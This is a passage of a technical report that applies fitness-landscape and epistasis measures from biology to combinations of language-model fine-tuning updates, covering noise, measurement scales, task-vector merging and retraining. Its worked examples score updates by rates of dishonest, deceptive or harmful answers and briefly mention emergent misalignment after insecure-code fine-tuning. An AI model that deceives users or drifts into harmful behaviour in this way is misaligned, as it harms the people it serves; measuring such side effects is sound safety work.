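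Szendro and colleagues prefer a simpler model called Rough Mount Fuji, which takes an additive slope and adds an independent random number to each genotype's score.

### What measured landscapes look like

Weinreich and colleagues (2006) measured resistance to the drug cefotaxime for all 32 combinations of five mutations in a bacterial gene for β-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. Together the mutations raise resistance by a factor of at least 40,000, and the genotype with all five is the only peak. A bacterium could acquire the five mutations in 120 different orders, but resistance rises at every step in only a small fraction of them, as Manhart and Morozov (2013) note in *Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes*.

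Ferretti and colleagues compare the β-lactamase landscape with a landscape of five harmful mutations in the fungus *Aspergillus niger*. The β-lactamase landscape has a γ of 0.85 and an r/s of 0.43. The fungal landscape has four peaks, a γ of 0.33 and an r/s of 0.89. In an NK model with five sites, these γ values would correspond to K values of about 0.6 and 2.7, out of a maximum of 4.

Szendro and colleagues calculated the same measures for ten published landscapes. Because the measures depend on size, they used averages over subsets of four mutations, which have at most 24 open paths. Six of the ten are shown here with a simulated random landscape:

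| Landscape | Mutations in the study | r/s | Additive share of variance | Peaks | Open paths (of 24) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Methylobacterium*, mutations that evolved together | 4 | 0.12 | 99% | 1 | 24 |
| *E. coli*, mutations that evolved together | 5 | 0.29 | 94% | 1.1 | 16.8 |
| β-lactamase, cefotaxime resistance | 5 | 0.42 | 89% | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Yeast, individually harmful mutations | 6 | 1.18 | 66% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
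| *Aspergillus*, individually harmful mutations | 8 | 1.30 | 55% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Terpene synthase, a plant enzyme | 9 | 1.32 | 38% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Simulated random landscape | 4 | 2.42 | 27% | 3.2 | 1 |

The β-lactamase subsets have 1.5 peaks on average, but the full landscape has one, so the fifth mutation must open an uphill path from some of the smaller peaks. Mutations that evolved together give the smoothest landscapes, partly because of a selection effect: evolution could only have assembled them along an open path. Updates that a developer kept because they work well together would be similarly biased towards smooth landscapes.

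Ranking all ten landscapes by number of peaks gives the same order as ranking them by r/s, and Szendro and colleagues conclude that the measures are more or less equivalent. I would not rely on that equivalence for a single landscape. When Ferretti and colleagues simulated 10,000 Rough Mount Fuji landscapes with five mutations, the squared rank correlation between the number of peaks and r/s was only 0.60.

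### A landscape with 514 peaks that is easy to climb

Researchers have now measured much larger landscapes. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (*A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, 2023) edited nine DNA letters in an *E. coli* gene that affects resistance to the antibiotic trimethoprim. With four options for each letter, there are 262,144 possible variants. They grew the variants together in the presence of the drug, in six parallel cultures, and estimated the fitness of 99.7% of the variants from how common each was before and after growth.

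Most variants had a broken enzyme. The analysis covered the 135,178 genotypes that were functional or next to a functional one, and found 514 peaks, most of them lower than the unmutated gene. But 76.5% of a million simulated uphill walks ended on one of the 74 high peaks. Only 21% of the shortest paths to a high peak from five steps away are open, meaning that fitness rises at every step, but there are so many paths that high peaks are still easy to reach. The average genotype has about 1,200 open shortest paths to high peaks and two to low ones.

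Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, reproduced this result but dispute how surprising it is. Papkou and colleagues had stated that a completely random landscape would have about as many peaks. Li and Zhang found an error in that calculation and put the actual number of peaks at 9% or 35% of the random expectation, depending on which genotypes one shuffles. In six measured landscapes, the chance of reaching the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32% to 97%. Rough Mount Fuji landscapes of the same size and ruggedness generally gave an equal or higher chance. The correction seems right to me, and it means that a raw count of peaks is hard to interpret without a random baseline. High peaks are easy to reach in some rugged landscapes, but one can't assume this of a new one.

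### Climbing a landscape and forecasting a score

A developer who tries updates one at a time and keeps each one that improves a score is climbing a fitness landscape. Ruggedness indicates whether this search is likely to get stuck. Forecasting the side effects of an untested combination of updates is a different problem, and its difficulty depends on how large the interactions between updates are and how many updates each interaction involves.

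A landscape can be very rugged and still be predictable from a few measurements, as the first of two invented examples shows. Ten mutations form five pairs. Each pair adds 1 point if the genotype carries both of its mutations or neither, and nothing if it carries only one. This landscape has 32 peaks, and its roughness-to-slope ratio (r/s) is infinite because every mutation's average effect is zero. But all the interactions are pairwise, so 56 measurements, covering the unmutated genotype, the 10 single mutants and the 45 double mutants, are enough to predict every other score exactly.

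In the second landscape, each mutation adds 10 points, and every genotype also gets its own random bonus of between 0 and 9 points. Each added mutation still raises the score, so there is one peak, and it can be reached by adding the mutations in any order. But the bonus of an untested genotype can't be predicted from measurements of other genotypes, so a forecast of its score can miss by several points. If the score were the percentage of a model's answers that are dishonest, a few points could separate an acceptable model from an unacceptable one.

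The *E. coli* landscape is closer to the first case. Papkou and colleagues report that interactions among at most three positions explain 93% of the variation in fitness. The review *How far can you go?* describes a later analysis that reached 90% of the predictive power with about 1,400 genotypes, or 7.8% of the functional ones. The outcome of evolution remained hard to predict. Walks from the same starting genotype ended on about 30 different high peaks on average, and only 36% of the walks ended on the most common one.

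In practice the two problems are related, because epistasis causes both. The GraphFLA study compared dozens of machine-learning models on large collections of biological landscapes, and the models were less accurate on the more rugged ones, so ruggedness is a reasonable warning sign that forecasts are likely to be less accurate. For fine-tuning, r alone is more informative than r/s, because it is the typical error of an additive forecast in the units of the behaviour.

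### How noise makes a landscape look rugged

Measurement error looks like epistasis. Suppose each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ. The additive model fits only L + 1 numbers to 2^L scores, so it absorbs little of the error, and the rest ends up in the roughness:

expected r² = true r² + σ² × (1 − (L + 1)/2^L)

Measurement error changes the slope much less than the roughness, because the slope averages over all the genotypes. Half of the error variance goes into r² with three mutations, and 99% with ten. A three-mutation additive landscape with the example's slope of 3.25 and an error of 1 point per score would have an r/s of about 0.22, practically the same as the 0.23 that real interactions produce in the example.

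Behaviour scores for language models are often noisy enough to make an additive landscape look rugged. A 5% rate of dishonest answers, estimated from 400 answers, has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If four updates each change the rate by about one point and their effects add up perfectly, the measured roughness-to-slope ratio (r/s) will still be around 0.9, twice the value for β-lactamase. To correct for this, researchers need to score each model several times, estimate the noise variance σ², and subtract its contribution from r². An additive landscape with independent errors is by definition a Rough Mount Fuji landscape, so some of that model's good fit to biological data may be due to measurement noise.

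Noise also creates false peaks. If ten updates have no effect on a behaviour, the measured scores are pure noise, and the landscape will appear to have about 93 peaks. Real landscapes contain patches like this. Papkou and colleagues had little power to detect fitness differences below 5%, and 11% of neighbouring genotypes differed by less than that. When they treated such neighbours as equally fit, the high peaks were still reachable, but the walks were longer. Li and Zhang also expect measurement error to make landscapes look more rugged, and high peaks harder to reach, than they really are.

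Noise has a smaller effect where the landscape is already rugged. In the GraphFLA study's simulations, noise of a fifth of a standard deviation raised the frequency of reciprocal sign epistasis only from 18.9% to 19.8%. With ten updates, checking a suspected peak requires new scores for only eleven models, the peak and its ten neighbours.

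## When is an interaction only an effect of the measuring scale?

Additive effects can look epistatic because of noise or because of the measurement scale. More samples reduce the noise but don't change the scale.

Suppose a language model gives harmful answers to 1.8% of test questions. The odds are the rate of harmful answers divided by the rate of harmless ones, and the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is −4. Each of three fine-tuning updates adds 2 to the log-odds, whatever other updates the model contains. The rate follows from the log-odds s:

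rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

| Updates in the model | Log-odds | Rate of harmful answers | Increase from the latest update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −4 | 1.8% | – |
| One | −2 | 11.9% | 10.1 points |
| Two | 0 | 50.0% | 38.1 points |
| Three | +2 | 88.1% | 38.1 points |

For any two of the updates, the epistasis in the rate is 50 − 11.9 − 11.9 + 1.8 = 28 percentage points. In the log-odds it is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. If the rate had only single effects and pairwise interactions, the model with all three updates would be at 116%, which is impossible. Its actual rate is 88%, so the rate also has third-order epistasis of −28 points.

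### Global and specific epistasis

Biologists call this pattern global epistasis. Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin (2018), in *Inferring the shape of global epistasis*, describe it as mutations that act additively on an unobserved trait, which a nonlinear function then turns into the measured phenotype. In symbols,

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … and score = g(s)

where each x is 1 if the mutation is present and 0 if it is absent, each b is a fixed effect, and g is the curve. In the example, s is the log-odds and g is the formula for the rate.

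Specific epistasis is an interaction between particular mutations that remains on every such scale. Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues (2025) call it network epistasis in *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* and point out that it is much harder to measure. For ten mutations, a model with purely global epistasis needs eleven parameters plus a few for the curve, while a pairwise model needs 56.

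The 28 points are real in the sense that a model with both updates gives harmful answers half the time. But a developer who works in log-odds can predict that 50% rate from the rates of the base model and the two single-update models, without assuming any interaction.

Usually only part of an interaction comes from the scale. In the earlier deception example, the rate was 1% for the base model, 3% with update A, 4% with update B and 30% with both. Adding the two increases to the base rate predicts 6%. Adding the changes in log-odds instead predicts 11.3%, close to the 12% from tripling and then quadrupling the base rate. The scale therefore explains about 5 points of the 24-point gap between 6% and 30%, and an interaction of 1.2 remains in the log-odds.

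### What a change of scale can't remove

If adding an update raises the score, it also raises the logarithm of the score, its log-odds and any other increasing function of it. So an update that raises the score in one background and lowers it in another does the same on every increasing scale. This is sign epistasis, and no increasing scale can remove it, because additive effects have the same direction in every background. It occurs in the other version of the deception example, in which the model with both updates deceives users in only 1% of conversations. Update A raises the rate from 1% to 3% on its own, but lowers it from 4% to 1% when B is present.

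The number of peaks doesn't change either. Schulte and colleagues note that an increasing function of an additive trait always gives a single-peaked landscape.

Magnitude epistasis in a single pair of updates is much weaker evidence of a specific interaction. If each update has an effect both with and without the other, and neither effect changes direction, some increasing transformation of the scores will make the effects additive. The experimenter therefore can't tell from four models whether the interaction is specific without a reason to prefer one scale.

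A third update, C, allows a further test, which can work even if every update raises the score in every background. Suppose A scores 14 and B scores 13, but A with C scores 16 and B with C scores 17. If the updates had additive effects on a hidden trait, A's effect would have to be larger than B's according to the first comparison and smaller according to the second. The interaction must therefore be specific, at least if the score increases with the trait.

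A curve that rises and then falls, unlike one that only rises, can make a helpful change harmful even when the underlying effects are additive. Bank describes Fisher's geometric model, in which fitness depends on how far a trait is from its optimum, so mutations whose effects on the trait add up can show strong epistasis for fitness. The same can happen with a score for caution. Suppose a model refuses 5% of borderline requests, the ideal is 15%, and each of two updates adds 8 percentage points. The base model is 10 points below the ideal, each single-update model is 2 points below it, and the model with both updates is 6 points above it. Each update moves the base model closer to the ideal but moves a model that already has the other update further away, although their effects on the refusal rate are exactly additive. It would therefore be better to analyse the refusal rate itself than a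 rating of how appropriate the refusals are.

### Floors, ceilings and thresholds

Most measurements have a lowest and highest possible value, and mutations seem to lose their effect near either limit. For example, if one mutation has already broken an enzyme, a second mutation that would have broken it on its own has no further effect.

The measuring scale can create apparent interactions across large parts of a dataset. *Variations and predictability of epistasis on an intragenic fitness landscape* reanalysed the *E. coli* landscape of Papkou and colleagues and concluded that the interaction between two mutations often changes with the genetic background. Two criticisms of this analysis seem right. A referee objected that 93% of the genotypes are at the fitness floor, which could produce much of this variation by itself. The analysis also counted an interaction only if it exceeded 0.05,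 so a pair of mutations with an interaction of 0.06 in one background and 0.04 in another appeared to change type.

A threshold is an extreme case of a nonlinear scale. Suppose a judge model rates answers for harm from 0 to 100, and the base model's answers all get 10. Two updates each add 20 points, so answers get 30 with either update and 50 with both, and there is no interaction on this scale. But if the experimenter reports only the share of answers rated above 40, the base model and both single-update models score 0% and the model with both updates scores 100%, which looks like an interaction.

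The steps on a judge's rating scale may also be uneven, so that going from 10 to 20 does not represent the same increase in harm as going from 80 to 90. The β-lactamase landscape is a close parallel. The original study converted resistance measurements into fitness by drawing values from an exponential distribution and assigning them in rank order. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, by Sailer and Harms, recovered that exponential shape from the data. After Sailer and Harms corrected for it, about 20% of the epistatic coefficients changed sign, and two large favourable pairwise interactions that the original study had identified as important for the course of evolution fell to almost zero. Experimenters who rely on a judge's ratings can be more confident about the direction of an update's effect than about the size of an interaction.

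### Rates of exactly 0%

The log-odds of 0% is minus infinity, so an experimenter can't simply convert a zero and apply the epistasis formula. This matters for fine-tuning because the base model often shows no bad behaviour in the test, as with the original GPT-4o in the insecure-code experiment.

A common fix is to add half a count to each outcome, but the result then depends on the number of answers sampled. Zero harmful answers out of 400 becomes a log-odds of −6.7, and zero out of 4,000 becomes −9.0. We can infer from zero in 400 only that the true rate is probably below about 0.75%, so the log-odds could be anywhere below −4.9.

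A striking result may contain no evidence of interaction on the log-odds scale. Suppose that the base model and two single-update models each give no harmful answers out of 400, and the model with both updates gives 5%. These data would fit well with true log-odds of −11 for the base model, −7 for each single-update model and −3 for the model with both updates. Each update then adds 4 to the log-odds, whether or not the other is present. The model with both updates would have a true rate of 4.7%, and the other three would all give no harmful answers about half the time.

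One can fit an additive logistic regression directly to the counts instead of converting the rates, which handles 0 out of 400 like any other count. Dupic and colleagues recommend a related method, censored (Tobit) regression, for proteins whose binding is too weak to detect. It treats each of these proteins' binding scores as lying somewhere below the detection limit. Neither method can recover information that the test didn't collect. To get that information, the experimenter needs more samples, or questions on which the base model sometimes fails.

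### Fitting the curve and the effects together

When nobody knows the right scale, biologists estimate it from the data. Sailer and Harms first calculate each mutation's average effect over all backgrounds, and add these averages to predict every genotype's score. They then plot the observed scores against the predictions. A nonlinear scale makes the points follow a curve, while specific interactions scatter them around it. Sailer and Harms fit a power function to this curve, use its inverse to straighten the data, and calculate the epistatic terms from the straightened scores.

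In simulated data with known interactions, the estimated terms matched the true ones with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.93 after the correction and 0.24 without it. In another simulation, a shallow saturating curve applied to five purely additive mutations produced spurious interactions up to the fourth order.

Five of the seven published landscapes in the study were nonlinear. In three of these, combined mutations had less effect than the sum of their individual effects, and in two they had more. But every landscape still had at least one statistically significant interaction among four or more mutations after correction for this nonlinearity. The scale also distorts high-order interactions more than low-order ones. In data on a DNA-binding protein, the corrected and uncorrected pairwise terms agreed closely (R² of 0.95), but the third-order terms agreed much less (R² of 0.43).

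This procedure has a weakness in its first step, which averages effects on the uncorrected scale. Otwinowski and colleagues avoid this by estimating the hidden effects and the curve together, choosing those that make the data most probable. Their curve is a flexible spline that can only increase. A later program, *MoCHI*, can also fit pairwise interactions on the hidden scale, using a sum of S-shaped functions as the curve.

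A sufficiently complicated curve can pass through every point and leave no epistasis, so Sailer and Harms advise using the simplest curve that fits. Estimating the curve also requires scores from models that combine updates. A base model and ten single-update models supply eleven scores, but the additive part of the statistical model already has eleven adjustable numbers, so these scores can't be used to estimate the curve.

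Log-odds are a reasonable scale to choose in advance for rates of a behaviour. A language model computes a number for each possible next word and converts these numbers into probabilities. The difference between two words' numbers is the log-odds of one against the other. If each update shifts these numbers by a fixed amount, the effects of the updates add up in log-odds.

That argument applies to a single question, not to an average over many. Suppose that half of the test questions start at a log-odds of 0 and half at −8, and that two updates each add 2 to the log-odds on every question. The average rate is 25.0% for the base model, 44.2% with one update and 50.0% with both. Converting these averages to log-odds gives an interaction of −0.6, even though the updates don't interact on any individual question. Experimenters can avoid this by fitting a separate baseline for each question.

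Some biologists use "global epistasis" in another sense, for any pattern in which a genotype's fitness predicts how much a further mutation will change it. The usual pattern is diminishing returns, where beneficial mutations help less in fitter backgrounds. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* (Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can arise without any hidden trait. In a completely random landscape, a mutation added to an unusually fit genotype will probably lower its fitness, because most genotypes are less fit. Plotting each mutation's effect against the fitness of its background then gives a slope of about −1 and an R² of about 0.5. A single pairwise interaction in an otherwise additive landscape can also produce a trend. So if fine-tuning updates help less in better models, that alone doesn't show that their effects add up on a hidden scale.

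### The dispute over simple proteins

The importance of the scale is central to the disagreement between Park and Dupic. Park and colleagues used an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers, the lowest and highest measurable scores. Single effects explained a median of 59% of the variance in genotypes kept out of the fit without the curve, and 92% with it. Adding all pairwise interactions instead of the curve gave 87%, a smaller improvement than the curve alone. Using both gave a median of 96%, and at least 92% in every dataset. In each dataset, at most 2% of genotypes differed from the prediction by more than a fifth of the measured range.

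The curve helped most where many genotypes were at a limit of the scale. For one antibody tested against influenza B, 99.9% of the genotypes had the lowest score, and the curve raised the variance explained by single-mutation effects from 1% to 97%. This increase is less impressive than it looks because only about 65 of the 65,536 genotypes scored above the minimum. In their original analysis of the same data, Dupic and colleagues treated the mutations required for any detectable binding as essential and left them out.

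Dupic and colleagues replied that much of the apparent simplicity comes from the choice of reference. Park and colleagues had also calculated effects directly from the unmutated protein, but these effects gave poor predictions for genotypes with more mutations, with a median R² below 0.2. Dupic and colleagues attributed this to noise in the directly calculated terms, which most of the original studies had avoided by using least squares. With least squares, the predictions are the same from either reference, but the share of the landscape that counts as interaction differs.

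They also objected to the curve. Many of the datasets record binding energies, on which the effects of mutations should already add up, so fitting a curve could hide real interactions. In their simulation of twelve mutations with four pairwise interactions and no curve, the data still looked as if they were levelling off. In measurements of the same antibody against the H1 strain of influenza, some fifth-order terms reached 0.5. Dupic and colleagues put the standard error at 0.005. Allowing for the 32 genotypes combined in each fifth-order contrast raises it to about 0.03, still far too small for noise to explain those terms.

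Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, answered that the curve improved the fit for 17 of the 20 datasets. In seven of the nine datasets that record binding energies, many variants were outside the experiment's measurable range. In the H1 data, over 30% of the genotypes cluster near 9.5 on a logarithmic scale of binding strength, and none reaches 10. Single and pairwise effects explain 95% of the variance in that dataset with the curve and 87% without it. When Park and colleagues repeated Dupic and colleagues' simulation, the curve did not hide the interactions if the fit included pairwise terms. A fit with the curve and only single effects slightly exaggerated their importance. They also pointed out that their curve can't imitate sign epistasis, because it only increases.

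The cluster at 9.5 is good evidence of a ceiling, which would create some of the high-order terms but probably not all of them. When Dupic and colleagues tried a similar curve on their antibody data, the best model needed at most one order of interaction fewer. Other work supports both sides. In *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024) sampled from more than ten billion possible sequences and found remarkably simple rules for at least some proteins. In *Inferring genotype-phenotype maps using attention models*, Rijal, Holmes, Desai and colleagues (2025) suggest that epistasis may seem to explain little variance partly because researchers usually fit the additive effects first and treat epistasis as a correction.

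## What would count as a mutation in a language model?

All these measures start from a list of mutations, so anyone applying them to a language model first has to decide what counts as one mutation. Candidates include a single weight, a task vector, a dataset and a stage of training.

### Four candidates

A single weight seems the closest match to a letter of DNA. The genotype would be the list of weights that differ from the base model, and an experimenter could change any weight without training. But a model with a billion weights has about 5 × 10^17 pairs that could interact, and fine-tuning normally changes a huge number of weights at once, so experiments on single weights would reveal little about fine-tuning.

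With task vectors, the genotype is the list of vectors that the experimenter has added to the base weights θ. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) add a task vector τ at an adjustable dose λ, giving new weights θ + λτ. After ten fine-tuning runs to produce ten task vectors, an experimenter can build and test all 1,024 combinations without further training. Ilharco and colleagues tested every subset of eight task vectors. The order in which the vectors are added can't affect the final weights.

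If a mutation is a dataset, the genotype is the list of datasets in the training mix, and every combination needs its own training run. If a mutation is a stage of training, even more runs are needed. In genetics, a double mutant is the same organism whichever mutation came first, but a model trained on A and then B generally differs from one trained on B and then A. The genotype therefore has to record the order, and ten stages, each used at most once, give almost ten million possible sequences.

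| One mutation is | Genotype | Training runs for all combinations of ten | Does order matter? | What sets the dose? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A weight | Which weights have changed | 0 | No | Size of the change |
| A task vector | Which vectors the weights include | 10 | No | The coefficient λ |
| A dataset | Which datasets are in the mix | 1,023 | Only through shuffling | Number of examples, repeats |
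| A training stage | Which stages, in which order | Almost 10 million | Yes | Length, learning rate |

The rest of this report uses two of these constructions. In merging, the experimenter adds task vectors to fixed base weights. In retraining, the experimenter trains the base model from the start on the union of the chosen datasets.

Retraining also requires deciding how much to train on each dataset. If the run has a fixed number of steps, adding dataset B leaves fewer steps for dataset A, and the weaker effect of A can look like an interaction. If the run gets longer with each dataset, A keeps the same number of steps, but the total amount of training changes. Merging avoids this problem, but its results apply only to the particular vectors merged, since a second run on the same dataset would produce a slightly different vector.

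### Epistasis as a second derivative

For merging, calculus gives an exact expression for epistasis. Let f(θ) be the behaviour score of a model with weights θ, let θ₀ be the base weights, and let a and b be two task vectors. Adding a at dose s and b at dose t gives the score

F(s, t) = f(θ₀ + sa + tb)

The four models in the epistasis formula are the corners of a square, at doses of 0 and 1. The effect of a when b has dose t is F(1,t) − F(0,t), and the epistasis e is the change in this effect as t goes from 0 to 1. Writing both differences as integrals of derivatives gives

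e = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ aᵀ H(θ₀ + sa + tb) b ds dt

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f. Its entry in row i and column j measures how fast the effect of weight i on f changes as weight j changes. The product aᵀHb adds up these entries, each multiplied by the changes that a makes to weight i and b makes to weight j. If H hardly varies across the square, the integral is roughly aᵀHb, with H evaluated at the base model.

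A model with only two weights, u and v, shows how this works. Suppose that

f(u, v) = 10 + 4u + 3v + 2uv + u²v

The base model has both weights at 0, update a raises u by 1, and update b raises v by 1. The scores are 10 for the base model, 14 with a, 13 with b and 20 with both, as in the earlier example of magnitude epistasis, so e = 3. The only entry of H that matters here is the mixed second derivative, 2 + 2u. At the base model it is 2, so the approximation gives 2. Over the square it rises from 2 to 4, and its average is 3, the exact answer. The approximation improves as the doses get smaller:

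| Dose of each update | Effect of a alone | Approximate epistasis | Exact epistasis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.021 |

Halving the doses of small updates roughly halves their single effects, quarters their pairwise interactions and divides their third-order interactions by eight. Additive forecasts should therefore work better for small updates than for large ones. But the interactions also become harder to detect, because the noise in the scores stays the same.

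The integral requires a score that changes smoothly with the weights. The expected rate of harmful answers usually changes smoothly if the model samples its answers at random, since the weights determine the probability of each answer. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the score can jump, and only the four-corner formula still applies.

### Orthogonal task vectors can still interact

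Two task vectors are orthogonal if the products of their corresponding entries add up to zero. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different image tasks are usually close to orthogonal, with the largest exceptions among similar tasks such as reading handwritten digits and house numbers. Orthogonal task vectors can still interact. In the example above, a and b are exactly orthogonal because they change different weights, yet they have an epistasis of 3. Adding a twice combines two parallel updates with no interaction, since each addition raises the score by 4, from 10 to 14 to 18.

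Two small updates, a and b, interact unless aᵀHb is zero. This condition is the same as orthogonality only if H is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that all weights have the same curvature and no two weights interact. Neural networks don't have this property, because signals pass through successive layers whose weights multiply each other.

Tests on GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open language model, also suggest that the angle between two task vectors is a poor guide to how well they merge. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) merged pairs of task vectors and found good performance for both nearly orthogonal and correlated pairs.

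### The loss has a different Hessian

Much of the research on merging also uses a Hessian, but usually that of the training loss, which fine-tuning reduces. This can differ greatly from the Hessian of a behaviour. Suppose a model's output is u + v, the correct output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Update a raises the weight u from 0 to 1, and update b does the same to v. The output is 0 for the base model, 1 with either update and 2 with both, so it has no epistasis. The loss is 0.5 for the base model, 0 with either update and 0.5 with both, so it has an epistasis of 1, because the two updates together overshoot the correct output, as in the earlier refusal example.

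*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, the loss's Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and it remains even if the outputs respond linearly to the weights. The second contains the second derivatives of the outputs, each multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. When a model fits its training data almost perfectly, these slopes are close to zero for the usual losses, so the Hessian contains almost no information about how the outputs curve. The loss is also computed on the training examples, whereas a side effect such as dishonesty may show up only on other inputs.

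Either Hessian is far too large to calculate in full. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the loss's Hessian to a small set of directions taken from the task vectors. A similar shortcut works for a smooth behaviour score. Standard software can calculate the product Hb without writing out H, and the dot product of Hb with each of the other task vectors gives the approximate epistasis between b and that vector. Nine such Hessian products cover all 45 pairs among ten updates. This method takes little compute, but because it uses only the curvature at the base model, it would miss a third of the interaction in the two-weight example.

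### Weight disentanglement

Researchers who merge models usually want more than additive effects. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call a model weight disentangled if each task vector changes the outputs only on its own task's inputs. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x, D_t for the inputs of task t, and α_t for the dose of its task vector τ_t. The condition, for the whole range of doses considered, is

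f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_i τ_i) = f(x; θ₀ + α_t τ_t) if x is in D_t

f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_i τ_i) = f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to none of the tasks

This is stricter than zero epistasis. Take an input from task A and rearrange the epistasis formula, with A as the first update and B as the second:

f(11) − f(10) = [f(01) − f(00)] + e

The left side is the change that B causes in a model that already has A. The bracket is B's side effect on the base model, and e is the epistasis. Additivity requires only e to be zero, while disentanglement also requires the side effect to be zero. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from disentanglement by how often the merged model's predictions differ from the single-task model's. Like many measures of interference, theirs combines B's side effect with the epistasis.

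The definition also assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. That is reasonable for satellite photographs and handwritten digits, but honesty and helpfulness can both matter in the same conversation.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues wanted to know why merging works at all. A common explanation was that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network responds almost linearly. They tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using eight image classification tasks. In a linearised model, a first-order approximation replaces the network:

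f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + J(x)τ

J(x) contains the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For the smallest of three CLIP models, average accuracy was 48.4% before fine-tuning. Adding all eight task vectors raised it to 71.4% in the real network but only to 57.1% in the linearised one. The linear explanation was therefore incomplete. When the linearised model was trained directly, instead of being given vectors from ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy after merging the task vectors was 76.5%.

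They also repeated the experiment with randomly initialised networks. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on single tasks from 5.3% to 48.5%, but the merged model reached only 5.5%. The ability to combine task vectors therefore comes from pretraining and is not a general property of these networks.

A linearised model has no second derivatives, so its outputs show no epistasis whatever the task vectors. It can still have side effects, because a task vector shifts the output on every input by J(x)τ, and this shift may not be zero on the inputs of other tasks. Porrello and colleagues added eight linearised task vectors without scaling them down and got 87.2% of the accuracy of the single-task models. Since the outputs were additive and the vectors were unscaled, the shortfall must have come from these shifts. Penalising the shifts during training raised the figure to 97.6%. The penalty also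 helped on six language tasks with T5-base, a small text model.

In other follow-up work, *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove that the shifts vanish in a linearised model if different tasks rely on separate internal features. This separation also makes certain columns of the weight matrices orthogonal, though they describe orthogonality as a clue to the separation, not a direct cause. When they added a penalty that pushes each update's columns towards orthogonality, accuracy after merging rose from 84.1% to 88.2% on the largest CLIP model. The penalty also limits the size of the updates, so the improvement doesn't show that orthogonality was responsible. They acknowledge that tasks often share features in practice. Emergent misalignment would be an example if the same features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour.

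Sun and Raskutti prove disentanglement for wide networks with attention layers, up to an error that shrinks as the network gets wider. Their proof assumes that the functions the network can learn from the two tasks' data are orthogonal, which is different from assuming that the task vectors are orthogonal.

### Task vectors as approximate gradients

Merging and retraining are more closely related than they look. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, analyse plain gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole dataset and has the same learning rate η. After one step, the task vector is

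τ = −η ∇L(θ₀)

where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss. Adding the vectors for datasets A and B gives −η(∇L_A + ∇L_B), which is exactly one step of training on the sum of the two losses. So after one step, merging and retraining produce the same model.

They differ from the second step on. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients at the base model, and H_A and H_B the Hessians of the two losses. Multiplying out two steps gives

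merged weights − retrained weights = −η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A) + terms of order η³

The product H_A g_B appears because training on B changes the gradient for A. Joint training uses the changed gradient at its second step, but two separate runs can't. Zhou and colleagues' theorem covers any number of tasks and steps by adding up such products. Their paper prints the error term with a plus sign, but direct calculation gives a minus. Their upper bound on the sum grows roughly with the square of the number of steps and contains the factor αT + 1 for T tasks at dose α. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) prints this factor as αT − 1. That can't be right, because the error would then vanish whenever α = 1/T, which amounts to averaging the fine-tuned models, and averaging doesn't generally reproduce joint training.

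Retraining therefore has a second source of epistasis. In a merged model, the epistasis of two small updates a and b is about aᵀHb, where H is the Hessian of the behaviour f. Retraining on both datasets also moves the weights by an extra δ, which is η²(H_A g_B + H_B g_A) after two steps, and this changes the behaviour by about ∇f·δ. Both contributions are of order η², so neither can be ignored in general. Two datasets can therefore interact in retraining even if their task vectors don't interact when merged.

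The same products make the order of training stages matter. One step on A followed by one on B gives weights that differ from those produced by the reverse order by about η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

Real fine-tuning violates the theorem's assumptions. It uses small batches, so one epoch (a full pass through the data) can contain hundreds of steps, and it usually uses optimisers such as Adam that rescale each weight's gradient. Crisostomi notes that the proof does not extend to these methods, and that the error bound does not cover Transformers, the networks behind language models. Still, in experiments on image models, the task vector after one epoch had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the one after ten epochs on every task, and merging one-epoch models worked about as well as merging fully trained ones.

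A fully trained task vector still differs from a gradient step in more than length. *DisTaC* (2025) uses the fact that the gradient is zero at the end of training, which for small updates gives g + Hτ ≈ 0, where H is now the loss's Hessian. The update is therefore relatively short in directions where the loss curves strongly.

Halving a task vector also gives a different result from training at half the learning rate. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) shows that a task vector consists of accumulated gradients plus a correction for the way earlier steps changed later gradients. Halving the vector halves both parts, while halving the learning rate halves the first part and quarters the correction, to leading order. Researchers studying dose therefore have to specify whether they are scaling the vector or the learning rate.

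### Weak points of the comparison

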